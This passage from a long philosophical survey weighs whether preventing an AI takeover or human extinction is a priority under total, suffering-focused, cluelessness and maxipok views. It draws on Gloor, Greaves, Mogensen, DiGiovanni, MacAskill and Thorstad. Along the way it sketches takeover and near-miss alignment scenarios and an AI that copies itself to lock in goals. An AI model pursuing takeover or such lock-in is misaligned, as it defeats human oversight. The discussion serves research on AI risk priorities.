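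He is much less supportive of preventing extinction by other means. Space settlement could cause astronomical suffering even if most people were happy because, as in the argument from the procreation asymmetry, a small share of miserable lives could still be an enormous number.

However, Gloor estimates an 80 to 90% chance that a large-scale nuclear war or pandemic would only delay settlement, because the survivors would rebuild. Preventing such a catastrophe would make settlement somewhat more likely, but it would also spare humanity from rebuilding under worse conditions. With an 85% chance of recovery, a strict negative utilitarian should favour prevention if the rebuilt civilisation would cause at least 18% more suffering than ours, since 1/0.85 is about 1.18. Gloor thinks a rebuilt civilisation would more likely than not be worse, but tentatively judges that avoiding this doesn't outweigh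 the greater chance of settlement. He concludes that preventing such catastrophes is an unpromising priority for people mainly concerned with suffering, and may even be bad on their view.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more hopeful, because they expect future people to have at least some concern for others and far greater power to act on it. They note that measures against extinction often prevent lesser disasters that could leave civilisation in a worse state. In a critique of their work, Anthony DiGiovanni questions how secure their positive conclusion is, partly because many plausible moral views give extra weight to severe suffering. The gamble above supports his point. Optimism about human motives makes the bad future seem less likely, which can change the conclusion for someone who weights suffering at 5 or 8. Someone who weights it at 50 would also have to believe that the good future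 contained hardly any suffering.

### Alignment and the danger of near misses

If a takeover would lead to great suffering, alignment research looks valuable on a suffering-focused view. An AI that cared about suffering would use fewer conscious workers, or design them to be happy, even if that were less efficient. But alignment research may also produce AI that is almost aligned, and Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, has worried that slightly misaligned AI could be worse than AI with wholly alien goals.

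An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to create feeling minds except as tools, but an AI trying to create a good future for conscious beings will probably create a great many of them. A small mistake about what makes their lives good could then cause suffering on an enormous scale. Gloor gives the example of an AI that tries to make as many happy minds as possible but misunderstands happiness. People might also give AI a definition of suffering that leaves out some kinds of minds, or use obedient AI to serve a cruel ideology. Even if an AI were fully aligned, an enemy who knew it cared about suffering could threaten to cause some.

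Suppose that a wholly misaligned AI would cause 40 units of suffering, a successfully aligned one 19 and a near miss 300. Alignment research shifts some probability away from the first outcome, and a fraction *m* of that probability goes to near misses. The research reduces expected suffering only if

19(1 − *m*) + 300*m* < 40,

which means that *m* must be less than about 7.5%. These figures are invented, but they show why research that usually succeeds could still look harmful to someone who counts only suffering. On the total view, a near miss matters less relative to success, because success would also bring an enormous amount of happiness.

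Gloor thinks most near misses would cause no more suffering than an ordinary failure. He judges alignment research roughly neutral or slightly good on suffering-focused views if researchers pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and very good if they seriously try to avoid them. He favours systems that people can correct after deployment, and would avoid building a complete account of human values into early systems that may contain mistakes. He also suggests starting with AI that has a limited effect on the world but reduces conflict and prevents arms races, to give people more time. He is particularly positive about policy work that makes AI development careful and cooperative.

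### Cooperation between people with different values

People who disagree about extinction can still do better by working together. Suppose one group holds the total view, another holds a suffering-focused view, and each can pay for one project. The scores are invented, and the two columns use separate scales.

| Project | Total view | Suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|
| General work to prevent extinction | +100 | −10 |
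| Work aimed only at the worst futures | +2 | +50 |
| Alignment research that guards against the worst futures | +80 | +40 |

If each group funds its own favourite, the combined result scores 102 on the total view and 40 on the suffering-focused view. If both fund careful alignment research instead, and the second contribution achieves as much as the first, the scores are 160 and 80. Each group does better by its own standards, although neither has changed its mind or funded its first choice. The groups don't need to agree on how to compare their scales.

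Gloor recommends giving more weight to projects that are good by other people's values and less to those that are bad by them, particularly when many people hold those values. He expects AI safety, international cooperation, better institutional decisions and greater concern for nonhuman minds to appeal to both groups. He accepts that work to prevent extinction can be part of a fair compromise, because many people care deeply about it and it protects people alive today.

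This gives someone with a strongly suffering-focused view a different reason to support such work from the one in the robustness argument. She may still think that preventing extinction makes the future worse, but support it because others help to prevent the futures she fears most. If they stopped helping, she would have much less reason to support it, though she could still favour preventing an AI takeover that would lead to more suffering than human control would.

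## Cluelessness: when the long-run effects cannot be weighed

Someone can reject every suffering-focused and risk-averse view, feel certain that the total view is true, and still not know whether trying to prevent an AI takeover makes the world better. To apply the total view to an act, we need some idea of how the act will affect people millions of years from now. Philosophers call it cluelessness when we have no adequate grounds for judging whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than those of an alternative.

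This objection concerns the facts needed to apply a moral theory, not the theory's values. An impartial theory, which gives equal weight to people's interests wherever and whenever they live, may imply that an AI catastrophe would be bad without implying whether a grant to a safety laboratory would be good.

### Unknown effects that cancel, and some that don't

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) retells the story of Johann Kühberger, who is said to have saved another boy from drowning in the Danube. Kühberger later said the boy was Adolf Hitler.

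Much smaller acts also change history. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays both people by a few seconds, and then everyone they meet, which changes which children those people conceive and what those children go on to do. These later effects probably won't actually cancel out. If an act has 10,000 of them, each equally likely to add or remove one unit of value, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero. Helping the lady is therefore about as likely to make things worse overall as better.

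The effects do cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past leads to the same dictator. We should give the two stories equal probability, so they add nothing to the difference in expected value. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is no reason to hesitate.

Her reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Applying this principle everywhere leads to contradictions. For example, if we don't know a book's colour, we could give "red" a probability of one half by treating "red" and "not red" as equally likely, or one tenth by treating red and nine other colours as equally likely. Greaves replies that the principle needs limits, but that it is safe to apply to exactly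 matching stories. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues instead that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

Complex cluelessness arises when we have reasons to think that one act's long-run effects will tend to be much better than another's, other reasons to think they will tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated nets. Saving children affects the size of later populations, though parents may respond by having fewer children. People also reasonably disagree about whether a larger population would be better. The arguments that the world has too many people don't mirror the arguments that it has too few, so we can't assume they cancel.

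AI safety work has the same structure. It may prevent a takeover, but it may also lead to a near miss, or make AI just safe enough for a reckless developer to launch. These possibilities are not exactly matched by others in which leaving the work undone has the same effects.

### A range of values instead of one

Suppose a programme lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 0.01. If the future is worth 0 after a takeover and *v* under human control, the programme's expected gain is 0.01*v*. If *v* is 40, the gain is 0.4. But if the evidence allows any value of *v* from −50 to +100, the expected gain could be anywhere from −0.5 to +1.

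We can represent this state of mind with imprecise credences. A person has a set of probability functions that fit her evidence, rather than one function that assigns a single number to each possibility. The programme looks good on some of these functions and bad on others, so she cannot say that it is better or worse than doing nothing.

The two options aren't equally good either. If they were, a small bonus for doing nothing would make it the better choice. But with a bonus of 0.1, the programme's relative gain would range from −0.6 to +0.9, so we still couldn't rank the options.

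Greaves considers three rules for deciding what such a person may do.

| Rule | Condition | Verdict in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | An act is permissible if no alternative is better on every function | Both options are permissible |
| Restrictive | An act is permissible if no alternative is better on any function | Neither option is permissible |
| Supervaluational | An act's status is settled only where the functions agree | It is indeterminate which option is permissible |

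She thinks the third rule best explains why these choices feel so uncomfortable. Under the first two rules, both options have the same status, so a person could simply pick one, just as Buridan's ass should have picked one of its equally good piles of hay.

Imprecision prevents a ranking only when the range of reasonable values for *v* includes zero. If *v* could reasonably be anywhere from 10 to 100, the gain would run from 0.1 to 1, and the programme would be better on every function.

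Cluelessness can then affect a person who has only partial credence in the total view. The donor in the earlier example gave that view 0.6 credence, and prevention scored +100 on it. If that score could be anything from −50 to +100, and prevention scored −100 on the suffering-focused view, prevention's expected choiceworthiness would range from −38.5 to 51.5. The health programme's score of 4.6 falls within that range, even if we ignore the programme's own long-run effects. The donor can no longer rank the two, although her moral views haven't changed.

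### Malaria nets, wishes and the far future

Mogensen applies the liberal rule, which he calls maximality, to two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on each wish it grants to a critically ill child, which by GiveWell's estimate is more than the Against Malaria Foundation needs to save a young child's life. His argument has three main premises:

1. Nearly all of the difference in expected value between two donations comes from their long-run effects.
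2. Our evidence about those effects is so ambiguous that a rational donor's credences should be imprecise, and spread so widely that some of her probability functions favour Make-A-Wish.
3. A donor may choose an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function.

He concludes that a donor who cares only about the impartial good need not prefer the nets. If 10<sup>16</sup> future lives are at stake, a donation that saves one child but raises the chance of extinction by one in 10<sup>16</sup> loses as many lives in expectation as it saves. Nets could change that chance through their effects on population, economic growth and the environment, and no study could detect a change that small.

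The argument depends most on the second premise. Mogensen admits he can't prove it, since there is no satisfactory theory of how widely credences should spread. He appeals instead to an intuition he considers strong and widely shared.

A donor who accepts the first premise might switch to work on AI risk, which aims at the long run. Mogensen doubts that this escapes the problem, because nobody can observe whether such work achieves its ultimate aims. But a lack of evidence that something works is not by itself a reason to think it does harm. To show that the donor is permitted to ignore AI work, Mogensen would need a reasonable probability function on which another option does better, and he leaves that comparison to further research. He is inclined to believe that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their resources, have the right priorities, but he can't find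 a decision theory that supports those priorities without understating our ignorance.

### Ignorance about whether the future will be good

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reaches a different conclusion using ordinary, precise probabilities. It first argues that forecasts soon become unreliable. In Philip Tetlock's research, the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance within five years. Karl Popper argued that nobody can foresee the growth of knowledge, because anyone who knew a future discovery now would already have made it. Yet well-known estimates of how bad extinction would be assume that lives will remain good on average for between 100 million and ten billion years.

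According to this argument, if we know nothing about the future on that scale, then for every possible utopia there is an equally likely dystopia. The expected value of the long-term future is then zero, and preventing extinction is worth only the lives of the people who would have died in it.

The preprint applies this to a $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes. The original analysis, by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, counted 10<sup>16</sup> years of life at stake, and the programme beat GiveWell's top charities on five of six estimates. When the preprint counts only the 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> years that living people would lose, the programme beats them on one of the six.

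This result requires the chance of a good future to be almost exactly 50%. The preprint finds that 50.1% is enough for the programme to win again on most estimates. Suppose the 10<sup>16</sup> years would be either all good or all bad. If the chance that they are good is 50.1%, their expected value is 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> good years, fifty times what living people have at stake. At 49.9%, their expected value is just as large but negative.

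Someone who knows nothing about the far future can hardly be sure that the right figure is 50% rather than 49.9% or 50.1%. Greaves also denies that we must give a claim and its opposite equal credence whenever the arguments are inconclusive. If the person's credences cover that whole range, the years that living people would lose can't settle whether the programme is good. The ignorance that the preprint describes therefore seems to support Mogensen's conclusion better than the preprint's.

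### Possibilities nobody has thought of

All these calculations assume we can list the relevant possibilities. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we can't. Some possible futures have never occurred to us, and we can picture others only roughly. "Misaligned AIs take over", for example, covers futures that differ enormously in value. DiGiovanni therefore gives each strategy a range of expected values, based on all the plausible ways to fill in the details, and argues that these ranges don't let us rank strategies.

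DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to weigh every possible consequence, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no reason to expect a higher, lower or equal value.
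3. Our understanding of the total consequences of any two acts is that coarse.

It follows that we have no impartial justification for preferring any act to any other. DiGiovanni supports the third premise by pointing out that people trying to do the most good have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier judgements, and will probably discover more. The possibilities they think of may also be a biased sample, since people notice ideas that interest them.

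DiGiovanni rejects the natural reply that unknown possibilities cancel out, as they do in simple cluelessness. Discovering a new possibility, DiGiovanni argues, should change what we expect of the others, which breaks the symmetry. A commenter, Robi Rahman, replied that if discoveries show which way our estimates are wrong, we should correct them and act on the new estimates. DiGiovanni responded that the discoveries suggest corrections in several directions, with no clear overall result. This response is consistent, but it depends on the contested claim that we shouldn't simply make a best guess about the overall correction.

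In AI safety, unawareness affects our estimates of both how good a future would be and whether our work makes it more likely. The second problem remains even for someone who is sure that human control would be better. Suppose *v* is between 10 and 100, but the programme could lower the chance of takeover by as much as 0.01 or raise it by as much as 0.005. The expected gain again ranges from −0.5 to +1.

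On DiGiovanni's view, we can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate, so it doesn't follow that nothing matters. This weakens a reply discussed in the 2026 essay *A case for ignoring unawareness*, that if the argument is right, we have no reason to choose anything, so we may as well assume it is wrong. We would lose nothing by assuming this only if impartial consequences were our only reasons for acting. Someone who breaks a promise for the sake of the far future may be acting against a clear reason without having any real reason to do so.

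### Acting on a best guess

The most direct reply is to settle on one number and maximise expected value as usual. Greaves calls this the sceptical response and thinks it may be correct. Lewis (2023) reports in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that Mogensen calls it naive. Lewis favours precise guesses because he thinks they lead to better decisions. DiGiovanni objects that we can't judge which decisions are better in this sense without assuming precise probabilities.

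An example from the philosopher Adam Elga supports using precise numbers. Suppose someone's credence in a claim ranges from 10% to 80%. She is offered a bet that pays $15 if the claim is false and costs $10 if it is true, then a second bet with those payoffs reversed. Taking both guarantees her $5. But the first bet's expected value ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and the second's from −$7.50 to $10, so maximality permits her to refuse each one and give up a certain gain. Mogensen notes that to criticise her, we would have to deny that a series of individually rational choices is always rational.

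Everyday decisions also seem to support guessing. Greaves points out that choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children can meet all three of her conditions for complex cluelessness, yet most people make these choices without paralysis. DiGiovanni replies that we understand such decisions much better and have often succeeded in similar ones. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, another 2026 essay, questions where to draw the line between trusting a best guess and suspending judgement.

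A best guess may still be very unstable. The midpoint of the range from −50 to +100 is 25, which gives the programme an expected gain of 0.25. If the lowest reasonable value were −120 instead of −50, the midpoint would be −10 and the programme would have an expected loss of 0.1. Someone who must decide can reasonably act on her best guess, but she can't call the programme a safe priority if a change like this would reverse her verdict.

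*Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that an Effective Altruism Forum competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument attracted 76 essays. In the winning entry, Elliott Thornley argues that even imprecise credences can rule out some options. Suppose a researcher could stay at a fairly responsible AI company, leave to campaign for a pause, or try a compromise.

| Option | First probability function | Second probability function |
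|---|---|---|
| Stay at the company | 10 | 0 |
| Campaign for a pause | 0 | 10 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between staying and campaigning | 5 | 5 |

The coin toss beats the compromise on both functions, so the researcher has an impartial reason to prefer it. This would refute the claim that no such preference is ever justified. But it doesn't help her with the decision she most needs to make, whether to stay or campaign. One judge similarly objected that the best option on one function may look terrible on another. The three judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, said the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds.

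### Whether survival has a clearer sign

Another reply is that preventing an AI catastrophe is more clearly good in the long run than most acts. Malaria nets affect the far future only through side effects, whereas AI safety work is meant to prevent an event that could decide how the far future goes.

In a passage that *Axiological Cluelessness* quotes, Greaves and MacAskill add that the value of AI safety doesn't depend on whether the future is better than nothing. If AI could lock in the course of a long-lasting civilisation, that civilisation will exist either way, and the aim is to make it better. This is a good answer to someone who fears that every long future will be bad. But *v* already compares human control with an AI takeover, so a range that includes −50 allows for human control being much worse than a takeover. To exclude the negative values, we need reasons to think that people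 would do better than the AIs, such as people's chance to correct their own mistakes.

The answer also fails if the takeover would leave a universe without consciousness. We then have to compare the human future with nothing, as we do for any other cause of extinction, and the reasons to fear that the human future would be bad apply in full. Agreement among moral theories was firmest about this kind of AI catastrophe, but it is harder here to be sure that survival would be better in the long run.

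Even if survival is clearly good, an act meant to secure it may not be. Protecting AI systems from theft seems to have fewer ways to backfire than a worldwide ban on training them, so a person could be clueless about the ban but not about the security work.

### Setting aside what cannot be weighed

In 2025, Kollin and colleagues proposed bracketing, which means setting aside the consequences we are clueless about and basing decisions on the rest. If bracketing is right, DiGiovanni's first premise is false, because we can justify an act without judging its total consequences.

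Bracketing means ignoring the effects on later generations, because we can't weigh them, and counting only the people alive today whom an AI safety programme would save. Saving those people may still be a good reason to fund the programme, but DiGiovanni thinks people who accept bracketing should arguably favour causes with near-term benefits.

The result also depends on how we group the effects. As Aldred and Tremlett report, in the bottom-up version we assess how an act affects each person separately, leave out the unclear cases and add up the rest. In the top-down version, we assess the act's effects on groups of people and follow the verdict for the largest group that has a clear one. Suppose an act is clearly bad for one person, its effect on each of the others is unclear, and its effect on everyone together is clearly good. We would reject the act under the bottom-up version and recommend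 it under the top-down version.

An anonymous entry in the competition defends the bottom-up version by arguing that our reasons to help come from individual people. One judge found this appealing but doubted it would offer much guidance. A donation for malaria nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we may have no idea how to weigh the benefits against the harms. If we can't set those people aside, bracketing leads back to the original problem. DiGiovanni also objects that grouping effects one way rather than another seems arbitrary.

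### Whether AI safety suffers more than its alternatives

If Mogensen and DiGiovanni are right, malaria nets and AI safety have much the same problem. DiGiovanni thinks we are probably clueless about how any two acts compare. The objection then gives an impartial donor no reason to move her money from AI safety to health, or the other way round.

A difference between bed nets and AI safety appears only once we accept some reply to cluelessness. Bracketing, which sets aside the effects we cannot weigh, tends to favour bed nets, because researchers have good data on how many cases of malaria they prevent, while nobody has measured how much a safety grant lowers the chance of AI takeover. Precise best guesses tend to favour AI safety for someone who holds the total view and expects human control to go well. The claim that survival is more clearly good in the long run also favours AI safety,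 but only for measures that are unlikely to backfire.

### Paralysis for theories that forbid harm

Even simple cluelessness is a problem for theories that forbid doing harm, as *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2021) argues. Many people believe that we have stronger reason not to harm someone than to give someone an equal benefit. But even a drive to the shops changes who is born and who is on the road at what time, so over the centuries it will bring some deaths forward and prevent others.

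Suppose the drive will cause 1,000 early deaths and prevent 1,000 others. On the total view, these cancel out. If causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one, the drive has a net value of −1,000. People will also die if the driver stays at home, but then she only allows their deaths. The theory therefore seems to imply that we should do as little as possible.

A defender of the theory might reply that nobody has a complaint in advance, since the drive is as likely to help each person as to harm them. Or she might say that a driver isn't responsible for harms that result from other people's free choices. MacAskill and Mogensen think the most promising response is to accept a very demanding duty to benefit the long-term future, since large enough benefits could outweigh the harms that any active life causes. Someone who believes in strict limits on harming could then have a strong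 reason to work on preventing an AI catastrophe. But she would first have to know which acts improve the long-term future, and complex cluelessness makes it doubtful that she can.

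## From "good on nearly every view" to "top priority"

Suppose someone sets cluelessness aside and accepts that preventing an AI catastrophe is good on every theory she takes seriously. She still has to decide whether it should come before everything else she could do. Even people who care mainly about the long-term future disagree about this, because they could also try to make the future better if humanity survives.

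### Surviving and having a better future

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi compare an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which the person simply wastes her time or money. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. If a future after a catastrophe is worth nothing, the action is better than the baseline by

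(*P*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>)*K*<sub>b</sub> + *P*<sub>x</sub>(*K*<sub>x</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>).

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of a catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe. Someone who follows maxipok considers only the first.

MacAskill and Assadi give an example in which following maxipok makes the future worse in expectation. They imagine that small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. Governments can reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0% by forming a strong world government. But that government would permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% worse at all times. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the existential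 impact is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government therefore has a net value of −4, but a follower of maxipok would still form it.

The world government would be worth having only if the risk were above 5%. At 10%, for example, the government would gain 10 and lose 5. Someone who counts only existing people could also reject it at a risk of 1%, since a 1% chance of losing the rest of her life is less bad than living all of it under a government that makes it 5% worse.

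### Whether futures are either excellent or worthless

Maxipok would be a good guide if our actions could hardly change *K*, which would be true under an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. Dichotomy holds that nearly all possible futures are either extremely good or close to worthless, and that nothing we do can move the future outside these two clusters. If every future without a catastrophe were worth between 99 and 100, improving such a future would gain at most 1, whereas cutting the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10% would gain about 10.

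One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually work out what is best and do it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing arguments that could change his mind. Very rich people might keep finding selfish uses for their wealth instead of spending some of it on moral aims. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, their combined demand for wealth has no limit. Their moral aims could also be mistaken if, for example, they wanted to fill space with temples to a favourite god.

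Another argument is that goodness has a low upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. But if badness has no similar limit, survival may be a bad gamble, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of capped goodness.

The best use of resources might also be thousands of times better than almost any other likely use, so that a civilisation that missed it would achieve almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best product "valorium" but remain agnostic about the idea. Some evidence supports it. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But people's sense of brightness or loudness grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus,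 and feelings may behave similarly.

Their better objection to Dichotomy is that different groups may control different parts of space. Suppose groups that produce valorium control 10% of all resources, and everything the others produce is worth nothing. A future without catastrophe is then worth 10 out of a possible 100. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90%, raising these groups' share to 11% gains 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe by one percentage point gains only 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. So even if valorium is all that matters, improving the future could be worth more than making catastrophe less likely.

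Another defence of maxipok is that the effects of everything except an existential catastrophe will eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. An AI that enforced a constitution could copy itself, keep backups and check that its goals never changed. Groups that settled other star systems might also hold them indefinitely, because the distances would make them easy to defend. Besides, if only extinction had lasting effects, we should aim to preserve any civilisation that began on Earth, including one that AIs might build after killing everyone. This defence would therefore give us no reason to work on alignment.

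### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom only called maxipok a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. We should compare it with the other rules people might follow. Its defenders can argue that most kinds of lock-in would leave the future with less than a tenth of its potential value, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes anyway. Maxipok is also easier for rivals to agree on. China and the United States might cooperate to avoid extinction, but they are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions should last forever.

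These are good reasons to use maxipok when we know little about an action's other effects, but not when we can already see the downside, as in the world government choice. Maxipok is also a rule of thumb for people concerned with the long-term future, so it can't establish that preventing catastrophe comes first on nearly every moral theory.

Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short version of the argument, proposes the broader aim of working on "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. Examples of this work include writing treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, preventing one country or company from controlling advanced AI, and deciding how to treat digital minds before those decisions become permanent. Preventing an AI takeover would stay on the list and be just as valuable in absolute terms,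 but other work would compete with it for priority.

### The 2025 symposium

In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held a written debate, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), on whether extra effort does more good by reducing the chance of our extinction or by increasing the value of futures in which we survive. "Our extinction" meant the extinction of all intelligent life that began on Earth. MacAskill pointed out that, on this definition, most alignment work counts as improving the future rather than preventing extinction, because AIs that killed all humans could carry on a civilisation of their own. He put the chance of passing a point of no return towards total extinction this century at roughly 1% to 5%.

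Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, estimated about a 90% chance that AI will wipe out the biosphere this century unless there is a well-enforced global moratorium. He doubted that the AI would be conscious or matter morally, so he counted this outcome as extinction. He also thought the danger was too close for work on the long-term future to produce results in time. He and MacAskill disagreed largely about what AI will do and what it will be like, not about moral theory.

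Mogensen raised a problem for people who want to improve the future. Extinction is permanent, but changes in values and institutions may wear off unless lock-in happens soon. MacAskill thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much. MacAskill also argued that work on better futures is far more neglected, since people will pay to avoid being killed but few care how civilisation uses resources outside the solar system.

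Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, thought a spacefaring civilisation would by default achieve only 0.0001% of the value it could. On that estimate, adding one percentage point to the chance of a future with 1% of the possible value is worth a hundred times as much as avoiding extinction. The estimate depends on a demanding view of value, and John accepted that hardly anyone else shares his exact values. He still spends more of his own resources on reducing extinction risk, partly because he would strongly prefer not to die in his 30s.

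Michael St Jules reached a similar ranking from a person-affecting view. He doesn't think creating happy people makes the world better, but he wants whoever exists to have a good life. Preventing extinction would save billions of people, but the number of beings who will live if humanity survives could be astronomical, so he thought it better to focus on how well their lives go. MacAskill objected that our actions will change who exists, so we would not be benefiting particular future people. St Jules answered that "wide" person-affecting views avoid this problem.

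The practical differences may be smaller. One reader observed that a more careful transition to superintelligence would reduce the risk of extinction and improve the future afterwards. Some priorities would still differ, since someone worried about extinction would see more value in methods for controlling AI, while someone worried about lock-in would see more in work on the rights of digital minds.

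### How much this century's survival is worth

The total view gives preventing extinction an enormous value only if humanity would otherwise have a very long future. Thorstad examines this condition in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model from Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century. The expected value of the future is then

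*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If humanity gets through this century, it gains the century itself and then faces the same prospects again. Surviving this century is therefore worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which simplifies to *v*/*r*. Suppose an action removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and has no effect on later risks. The chance of survival rises by *fr*, so the action is worth

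*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

In this calculation, the value of halving this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. If the risk is 20% per century, halving it this century adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries. If the risk is 2%, halving it adds one point to the chance of a future worth fifty centuries, so the gain is half a century in both cases. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove but less future to protect, and the two effects cancel out exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century.

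This greatly reduces the gap between the total view and person-affecting views. Suppose a century contains ten billion lives and the risk is 20%. Removing 1% of this century's risk is worth 100 million lives on the total view. If the catastrophe would happen soon, the same action saves about 16 million existing people in expectation. The action is then worth about six times as much on the total view as on a view that counts only existing people. With Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, it was worth more than a million times as much.

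The result doesn't make prevention a poor use of money. A health charity can save about 200 lives with $1 million. On the total view, the same spending on prevention would have to remove one part in 50 million of the century's risk to do as much good. That may well be possible, but we would have to estimate what the work achieves, as we would for any other cause.

The value of reducing AI risk also depends on AI's share of the total risk. If AI accounts for 60% of the total, as Ord's estimates imply, removing a fraction *f* of the risk from AI is worth 0.6*fv*. Lower estimates of AI risk would reduce that share. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that doubts about how likely an AI catastrophe is may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

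Thorstad tests whether more generous assumptions would restore the enormous numbers. If the value of each century grows linearly, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half of this century's value when the risk is 20%, and fifty times its value when the risk is 0.2%. Even an action that cut a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century's value. Optimists about survival have more reason to protect the future than pessimists do, because they expect it to last longer.

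### If the danger is temporary

Many people who think the present risk is high also expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that technological civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it. Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level. Let *S* be the value of the safe period that follows. *High risk, low reward* gives the value of removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk as

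*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *fr*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>*S*.

The first term is the action's gain during the dangerous period, which is at most *v*. The second is the extra chance of reaching the safe period, multiplied by the value of that period. The table shows the result, in centuries of value, for an action that removes a tenth of a 20% risk.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
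|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Prevention can therefore be worth a great deal, but only if the risk soon falls very low and stays there. Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> lives assumes that humanity survives on Earth for a billion years. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to average less than about two in a million per century. Thorstad uses this example to show that a seemingly tiny increase in the chance of surviving for a billion years can require an enormous fall in the risk per century.

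He doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall. People may become wiser, but he finds little evidence that they will become wise enough to reduce the risk that much. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars could hardly stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

Thorstad takes an economic argument from Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. Societies can be expected to spend more on safety as they get richer, so risk could rise at first and later fall towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when the worst risks come from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could also send one towards it. Each country would also prefer others to pay for protection that benefits everyone.

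*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if an AI's values become fixed before anyone recognises a danger, the AI may underestimate it and never take precautions. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that when extinction seems more likely, people have less reason to invest in the distant future, including in measures that would reduce the risk, so a dangerous period could last longer.

Thorstad sets aside the most important possibility here, that advanced AI could itself end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage every other risk. If that happened this century and risk then fell to 0.01% per century, removing a tenth of a 20% risk now would be worth 200 centuries. Someone who expects this has a strong reason to make the first such system safe. But that reason depends on a specific prediction about AI, which agreement among moral theories doesn't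 support.

The prediction also affects the world-government case, because how much freedom it is worth giving up for safety on the total view depends on how long the danger would otherwise last. MacAskill and Assadi's verdict makes sense if the threat from terrorists ends with this century. But if a 1% risk recurred every century, humanity could expect to last only about 99 more centuries without the world government. With it, humanity might last 10,000 centuries, each 5% worse, which together would be worth 9,500 ordinary ones. On the total view, it would then be much better to have the government.

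### When other duties come first

Someone can think preventing an AI catastrophe is very good and still believe she has a stronger duty to do something else. Contractualists, for example, often compare the claims of individual people and deny that many small claims can add up to outweigh a large one. Thorstad cites Emma Curran's 2022 work as one of several challenges to the assumptions about aggregation in the case for reducing existential risk.

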